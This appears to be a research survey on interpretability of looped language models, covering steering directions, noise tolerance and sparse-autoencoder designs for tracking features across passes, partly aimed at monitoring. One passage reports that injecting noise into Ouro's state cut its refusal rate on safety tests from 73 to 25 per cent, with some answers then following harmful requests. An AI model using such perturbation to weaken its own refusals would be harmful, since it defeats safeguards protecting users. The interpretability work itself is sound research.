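Steering a model along a direction that predicts correct answers does not necessarily make it answer more questions correctly. Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a steering direction for Ouro-RLTT, including a probe's weights, the average state of successful answers minus that of unsuccessful ones, the gradient of a probe's score, and three small trained adapters. None consistently improved the answers to new questions.

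The most ambitious attempt at steering used an adapter trained with reinforcement learning. Reward rose during training, but on 12 new tasks with four answers each, 23 of the 48 answers were correct, compared with 22 for a random direction of the same size and 21 without steering.

These tests are too small, and their edits too weak, to show which cause of failure applies. Some methods were tested on only six tasks. The largest edits had a root-mean-square size of about 0.0003 for the uncalibrated directions and 0.016 for the calibrated ones. Kirin confirmed that the edits reached the output and that stronger edits had larger effects, so the edits worked mechanically. But useful edits could need to be much larger than those tested.

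The choice of direction is also doubtful. The probe's weights and the difference between the average states for successful and unsuccessful answers had a cosine similarity of only 0.10, although both are meant to separate the two groups. Background variation in the state affects the probe's weights and may explain part of this mismatch.

Kirin then trained an adapter to create the missing link between direction and outcome, pairing the addition of a fixed direction on pass 1 with correct answers and its subtraction with incorrect ones. On 90 new questions, adding the direction changed the success rate by 0.8 percentage points, with an interval from −3.6 to +5.0. Training the adapter also lowered the model's ordinary accuracy by 9.4 points. Kirin's best guess is that nothing in Ouro's original training connects such directions to success, but this short experiment could neither confirm nor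 rule that out.

### Recovering from random noise

The noise experiment by Olszowiec and colleagues, in which re-read loops recovered and carry loops did not, also measures how much disturbance each model tolerates. The table shows the overlap in wording between noisy and undisturbed answers, where 1 means identical answers. Noise is given in multiples of the state's size.

| Model | Type of loop | Noise ×1 | Noise ×2 | Noise ×4 | Noise ×50 |
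|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 2.6B | carry | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.00 | – |
| LoopUS 1.7B | carry | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Parcae 1.3B | re-read | – | – | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Huginn 3.5B | re-read | – | – | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Retrofitted OLMo-2 | re-read | – | – | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The re-read loops don't reproduce their original answers exactly, because one different word early on can change everything that follows. Running more passes doesn't make the carry loops less fragile. LoopUS ran for 20 passes and was as fragile as Ouro.

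Decay could explain why retrofitted OLMo-2 recovers. The linear part, with its spectral radius of 0.52, would alone reduce noise 50 times the size of the state to about 0.1 per cent of the state's size over 16 passes. In Huginn, a factor of 0.892 per pass would still leave noise eight times as large as the state. Huginn's recovery is probably due mostly to normalisation, which brings the state back to its usual size on the first pass. The noise then differs little from the random state in which Huginn starts.

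Olszowiec and colleagues also measured the distance between the noisy and undisturbed states on each pass, averaged over the generated tokens. From the first pass to the last, it grew about ninefold to tenfold in LoopUS, stayed roughly constant in Ouro 2.6B, and shrank by only 3 to 7 per cent in Huginn. The small decrease in Huginn is compatible with its recovery, because once the two answers use different words, their states should differ even if no noise is left. For the same reason, this comparison can't be used to estimate ρ.

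At twice the state's size, the noise changed the smaller Ouro model's behaviour without yet destroying its fluency. Ouro 1.4B refused 25 per cent of the requests in the safety tests, down from 73 per cent. Of the 73 answers Olszowiec and colleagues read in which a refusal had disappeared, only 12 followed the harmful request, while 24 answered a harmless misreading of it and 25 started reasoning without reaching an answer. The noise mostly damaged the model's ability to interpret the prompt, rather than pushing it consistently towards harmful behaviour.

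Tolerance to noise is also a poor guide to how a model will respond to a steering vector. Ouro's state has 2,048 dimensions, so noise as large as the state typically has a component of only about 2 per cent of the state's length in any given direction, whereas a steering vector of that size has its full length in a single direction. Ouro can therefore give a sensible answer under noise far larger than the steering vector needed to change that answer.

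## Sparse autoencoders trained at one pass

A sparse autoencoder learns thousands of features, together called a dictionary, so one that worked on every pass would give a monitor far more information than a single probe. No published work appears to fit a dictionary on one pass of a looped language model and test it on another, and none appears to train one on Huginn or Ouro. The nearest experiments use small recurrent puzzle solvers, ordinary transformers and image generators, so predictions for looped language models are inferences from those experiments and from the autoencoder's equations.

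### Where a change between passes enters the equations

Many recent autoencoders give each feature a threshold θ and treat weaker readings as absent (an activation function called JumpReLU):

a = W·h + b

fᵢ = aᵢ if aᵢ > θᵢ, otherwise 0

ĥ = D·f + c

The encoder matrix W has one row per feature, the decoder matrix D has one column per feature, and ĥ is the reconstructed state. Suppose the states on pass 3 differ from those on pass 2 in one simple way. The table shows what would have to change for the pass-2 dictionary to work equally well on pass 3.

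| Change between the passes | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| The average state shifts by Δ | b becomes b − WΔ | c becomes c + Δ |
| Every state grows by a factor s | b and θ are multiplied by s | c is multiplied by s |
| Every state turns by a rotation Q | W becomes WQᵀ | D becomes QD, and c becomes Qc |

A researcher can measure a shift or a change of size on unlabelled text and correct for it without retraining. A rotation affects both the encoder and decoder matrices.

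The size of the state matters because a feature counts as present only when its reading exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 2.5, doubling the state turns a reading of 1.3 into 2.6, so a feature that should be absent appears. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) found in *Mechanistic Permutability* that in Gemma 2, an ordinary transformer, the learned thresholds grow from layer to layer along with the norm of the state.

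A shift in the average state can build up over several passes. *Loop-μP* (2026) found that in trained models with eight passes, the changes made to the state by any two passes, excluding the last, were positively correlated. Repeating the same shift on every pass would produce this correlation, but other causes are possible. If such a shift raised one feature's reading by 0.6 per pass for every token, the reading would rise by 3.0 over five passes, and the feature would appear to be present in every token.

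### What a rotation does to one feature

Suppose a feature has an activation of 4 and a threshold of 2.5, and its encoder and decoder use the same direction of length 1. On the next pass, the feature has the same strength but a different direction. The old dictionary measures only its component along the old direction.

| Cosine between old and new direction | Reading | Recorded activation | Share of the feature's energy missed |
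|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 19% |
| 0.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0 | 100% |

At a cosine of 0.9, the dictionary captures 81% of the feature's energy, meaning its squared length. The feature disappears from the record once its cosine falls to 0.625, a rotation of about 51 degrees. With an activation of 3, it disappears after only 34 degrees. A moderate rotation therefore removes weak features first, which could look as if the model were gradually losing weak concepts.

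A sparse autoencoder can also record a rotated feature as a different one. If a feature of length 4 rotates to a cosine of 0.5 with its old direction, its component perpendicular to that direction has length 3.46. If the dictionary has another feature along that component, that other feature activates at 3.46, which is above the threshold, and the researcher sees the wrong concept.

Kirin's answer-ranking probes give a rough idea of the cosines to expect in Ouro. In this example, the cosines between passes 3 and 4 would give readings of 3.3 to 3.8, while those between passes 1 and 4 would give 1.1 to 2.2, below the threshold. This suggests that a dictionary would transfer well between late passes and poorly from the first. But the early probes were noisy, so the true rotation is probably smaller than measured, and a ranking direction may not be typical of the features an autoencoder finds.

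### Autoencoders on small recurrent puzzle solvers

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is a network with 27 million parameters that solves Sudoku, mazes and other grid puzzles. It runs for up to 16 steps. In each step, it updates a low-level state four times and a high-level state twice, adding the encoded puzzle again at every low-level update. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, trained autoencoders with 2,048 features on its 512-dimensional states.

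No Sudoku feature met the criterion for representing a single property, such as whether a cell is filled in correctly. The criterion was that a feature's correlation with one property had to be more than twice its correlation with any other. The features most closely related to correctness also peaked at different steps, three at step 0 or 1 and one at step 14.

A dictionary would need separate early and late features if the direction for correctness changed over the run. But the features could also be responding to different kinds of cells, and their correlations with correctness were only 0.31 to 0.37 in size. Rodrigues and Kang didn't test a dictionary from one step on another, but they list "cross step dictionaries" as future work.

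Rodrigues and Kang found that removing the 50 strongest features lowered Sudoku accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while removing 50 random features lowered it by 3.4. In another HRM, trained with gradients through each whole step, both removals lowered accuracy by 29.6 points. They conclude that the computation is spread widely over the state. However, they replaced the state with the autoencoder's reconstruction and compared the result with an untouched run, so much of the drop could come from reconstruction errors that both conditions share. Passing the state through the autoencoder without removing any features would show how much, and a transfer test would need the same control.

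This problem would be worse for a dictionary trained at another pass, because its reconstructions would probably be less accurate. Subtracting only the chosen feature's contribution from the original state avoids the problem.

Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, also trained autoencoders on HRM and on the Tiny Recursive Model, which uses a single shared module for all its updates. They fitted each dictionary at one point in the recurrence, chosen by how the states converge, and analysed its features there. Some features had a recognisable role; removing one from HRM, for example, mainly affected a pair of corridors in a maze. These experiments show that a dictionary fitted at one point can find meaningful features in a recurrent network, but not how far those features carry over to other points.

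### A concept inventory for Ouro and Huginn

Wang and Reid described the states of Ouro and Huginn as sparse sums without training an autoencoder. Their dictionary consists of Jacobian-lens directions, one for each ordinary word or word piece in the vocabulary. A method called gradient pursuit then selects a few of them for each state:

1. Find the direction with the largest positive dot product with the part of the state not yet explained.
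2. Refit the strengths of all the selected directions, without allowing negative values.
3. Subtract the result from the state and repeat, up to 50 times.

A concept counts as present in a state if it is among the first 25 selected and its strength is at least 5 per cent of the state's length. Its occupancy is the number of layers and token positions where it is present.

One prompt was a question about which currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002. Ouro gave the correct answer, the Italian lira. The occupancy of "Italy" rose on every pass, from 177 to 390, while that of "euro" peaked at 259 on pass 2 and then fell to 188. Huginn gave the wrong answer, the euro, and "Italy" and related words had a total occupancy of only 5 over the whole run. The inventory can therefore be used to track competing concepts through the loop.

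But occupancy can't show whether "Italy" keeps its direction from one pass to the next, because Wang and Reid computed a new set of lens directions for every virtual layer and matched them between passes by word. If the concept and its lens direction turned together, the occupancy would stay the same. To measure a turn, one would have to apply the directions from one pass to the states of another, or compare each word's directions between passes.

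The inventory also leaves out most of the state. Fifty directions explained 21.5 per cent of the variance in Ouro, 10.2 per cent in Huginn and 4.3 per cent in Qwen3.6-27B. Wang and Reid note that this order matches how easily each model's states can be decoded. The number of coordinates may also matter. By a rough calculation, the best 50 of 50,000 random directions would explain about 20 per cent of a random vector with Ouro's 2,048 coordinates and about 10 per cent of one with Huginn's 5,280. The share of variance alone is therefore weak evidence that these directions are the models' own features. A trained autoencoder could also find features that no single word describes.

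### Matching features between dictionaries

Feature numbering is arbitrary in each autoencoder, so feature 17 in one trained on pass 2 could correspond to feature 903 in one trained on pass 3. Balagansky and colleagues had the same problem when matching features between layers of Gemma 2. They paired every feature in one layer with one in the next, using the pairing that minimised the total squared distance between decoder directions. To account for the state's growth in magnitude across layers, they first multiplied each decoder direction by its feature's threshold and divided the encoder weights by it, which leaves the autoencoder's output unchanged.

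A language model then judged whether the written descriptions of paired features meant the same thing. Almost no pairs matched in the first layers, but the share of matches rose after layer 10, and some features persisted over several layers.

This method pairs features that have similar directions. In a loop, it would pair a feature that had rotated by 90 degrees between passes with a different feature, and so miss the rotation it was meant to detect. Pairing features by the tokens on which they are active avoids this problem, and the cosine between the paired features' decoder directions then measures the rotation.

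That cosine needs a baseline, because two autoencoders trained on identical states can also learn different features. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) trains two autoencoders on the same layer of an image model from different random seeds, pairs their features, and tests whether removing a feature's partner changes the model's output in the same way as removing the feature itself. Because one autoencoder may split a feature that the other keeps whole, the paper also tests replacements made of up to eight features. In a looped network, two autoencoders trained on pass 2 from different seeds would show how much difference to expect between the features of pass 2 and pass 3 if the representation did not rotate.

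Rodrigues and Kang's probes for the same Sudoku property on the same step of HRM had an average cosine of only 0.70 to 0.74 across seeds. A cosine of 0.7 between probes from two different steps would therefore not be evidence that the direction had turned.

Another option is to learn a map from one set of features to the next. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) trains a sparse model at each layer of an ordinary transformer to predict the next layer's sparse features, working backwards from the output. One of its controls is an identity map, which passes features on unchanged. In a looped network, if a single dictionary described two passes well and an identity map predicted the later features as well as a learned map did, the features would probably have kept their directions.

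### Four designs for a loop

| Design | Main advantage | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| One dictionary per pass | fits each pass closely | whether differences come from the model or from training the autoencoder again |
| One dictionary pooled over passes | each feature keeps its number on every pass | a large turn, by splitting the feature, or a small one, by averaging it |
| One dictionary for the settled state | one fit covers the late passes | everything that happens before the state settles |
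| A crosscoder | gives each feature a direction on every pass | that a feature stands for different concepts on different passes |

If a feature turns by 90 degrees on each of four passes, a pooled dictionary needs a separate feature for each of the four directions, because activations can't be negative. Each of these features is active on only one pass, so a researcher could mistake them for four specialised concepts, although they would be active on the same tokens on successive passes. If the feature turns only slightly, so that its directions on two passes have a cosine of 0.9, a single direction halfway between them has a cosine of 0.97 with both. A dictionary that uses this direction misses only 5 per cent of the feature's energy on either pass, which makes the turn easy to overlook.

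A sparse autoencoder trained on the settled state suits Huginn better than Ouro 1.4B, whose state keeps drifting. Good transfer between settled passes would be weak evidence about feature directions in general, because the states in those passes are nearly identical. A failure on an early pass would be as ambiguous as a probe's failure there.

**A crosscoder** reads the states from several places and describes them with one shared set of activations. A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series on interpretability, introduced the method for comparing layers and models. For a loop with T passes it would compute

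f = ReLU(W₁h(1) + … + W_T h(T) + b)

ĥ(t) = D_t f + c_t

Column i of D_t is the direction of feature i on pass t, so the cosine between column i of D₂ and column i of D₃ measures how far the feature has turned. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, and Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2026), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used crosscoders in this way to follow features as they form during training. They took the states from successive saved versions of a model instead of successive passes.

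Passes are harder to compare than saved versions, because the model's reasoning advances from one pass to the next. In Ouro's currency riddle, the lens showed "boots" and "shoe" on pass 1 and "Italy" on pass 2. If these concepts often occurred together in the training text, a crosscoder could represent them as one feature. That feature's decoder directions for the two passes would then have a low cosine even if neither concept's representation had changed. Tasks with changing intermediate values cause a related problem. A model following links between nodes might reach node 5 on pass 3 for one prompt and on pass 4 for another. One shared activation can't represent both cases, so the crosscoder would need separate features for "node 5 on pass 3" and "node 5 on pass 4", and the cosine between a single feature's decoder directions wouldn't compare them.

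A crosscoder is also hard to use for live monitoring. *SharedSAE* (2026), which builds one dictionary for several language models, reports that earlier joint dictionaries reconstruct states less accurately when the features are selected using only one model's states. A crosscoder trained on four passes may similarly be less accurate after pass 2, when the later states don't exist yet. *SharedSAE* gives each model its own encoder and decoder so that the dictionary can work with one model at a time, and a looped network could similarly use one encoder per pass.

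The closest practical comparison is a diffusion image generator, which runs the same network many times to remove noise from an image, although it also receives the step number. A different paper with the same short title, *SharedSAE* (2026), describes a trade-off in these models. Separate dictionaries fit each part of the network well but don't preserve which features correspond, while a dictionary shared over time does.

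Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, trained one dictionary on whole sequences of six states from Stable Diffusion 1.5. Much of each state could be predicted from the one before, so an ordinary dictionary used many of its features to represent content that the model was only carrying forward. Yeung and colleagues therefore fitted a linear map from each state to the next and trained the dictionary on the first state and the part of each later state that the maps did not predict. This dictionary explained 31 per cent of the unpredicted variance, compared with 18 per cent for the ordinary one, but only 47 per cent of the variance in the original states, compared with 58 per cent.

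The same approach could show on which pass a concept enters a loop. But if every feature rotated in the same way, the linear map would include that rotation and leave little of it for the dictionary to capture. A researcher would have to examine the map itself, or use it to carry each feature's direction forward, as Yeung and colleagues do.

### Neurons as a fixed basis

A looped network already contains directions that are identical on every pass, in the weights of its MLP neurons. In the simplest kind of MLP, neuron i computes

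aᵢ = σ(wᵢ·N(h))

and adds aᵢvᵢ to the state. The reading weights wᵢ and the writing direction vᵢ belong to the shared block, so neither changes between passes. Using neurons instead of a dictionary therefore removes the need for matching and for a baseline across seeds. For example, the neurons in Ouro's block that raise the probability of particular tokens push the state in the same directions on every pass.

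The tokens that activate a neuron can still change. If a concept moves from one direction to another, the neurons that read the old direction stop responding to the concept and other neurons respond instead. A simple test would correlate each neuron's activations on passes 2 and 3 over the same tokens. High correlations for most neurons would be evidence against a general rotation, at least among the features that the MLP reads. Low correlations would be harder to interpret, because a shift in the average state can also push neurons across their activation thresholds.

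A neuron's meaning can change between passes even though its weights don't. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which is largely why researchers developed sparse autoencoders. In a loop, a neuron might respond to one concept on pass 1 and another on pass 3, if the two lie along its reading direction at different times. A concept may also be spread across many neurons, so that no single neuron tracks it well. In a mixture-of-experts model, the router may select a neuron's expert on only one of the two passes.

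A transcoder combines some advantages of neurons and autoencoders. It is a sparse model that predicts a layer's output from its input, so it can stand in for an MLP. Because the MLP computes the same function on every pass, a perfect transcoder would work on all of them. One trained only on pass 2 could still fail on pass 3, where the inputs may differ from its training data. Training on several passes together should help, because the transcoder would learn the same function from a wider range of inputs.
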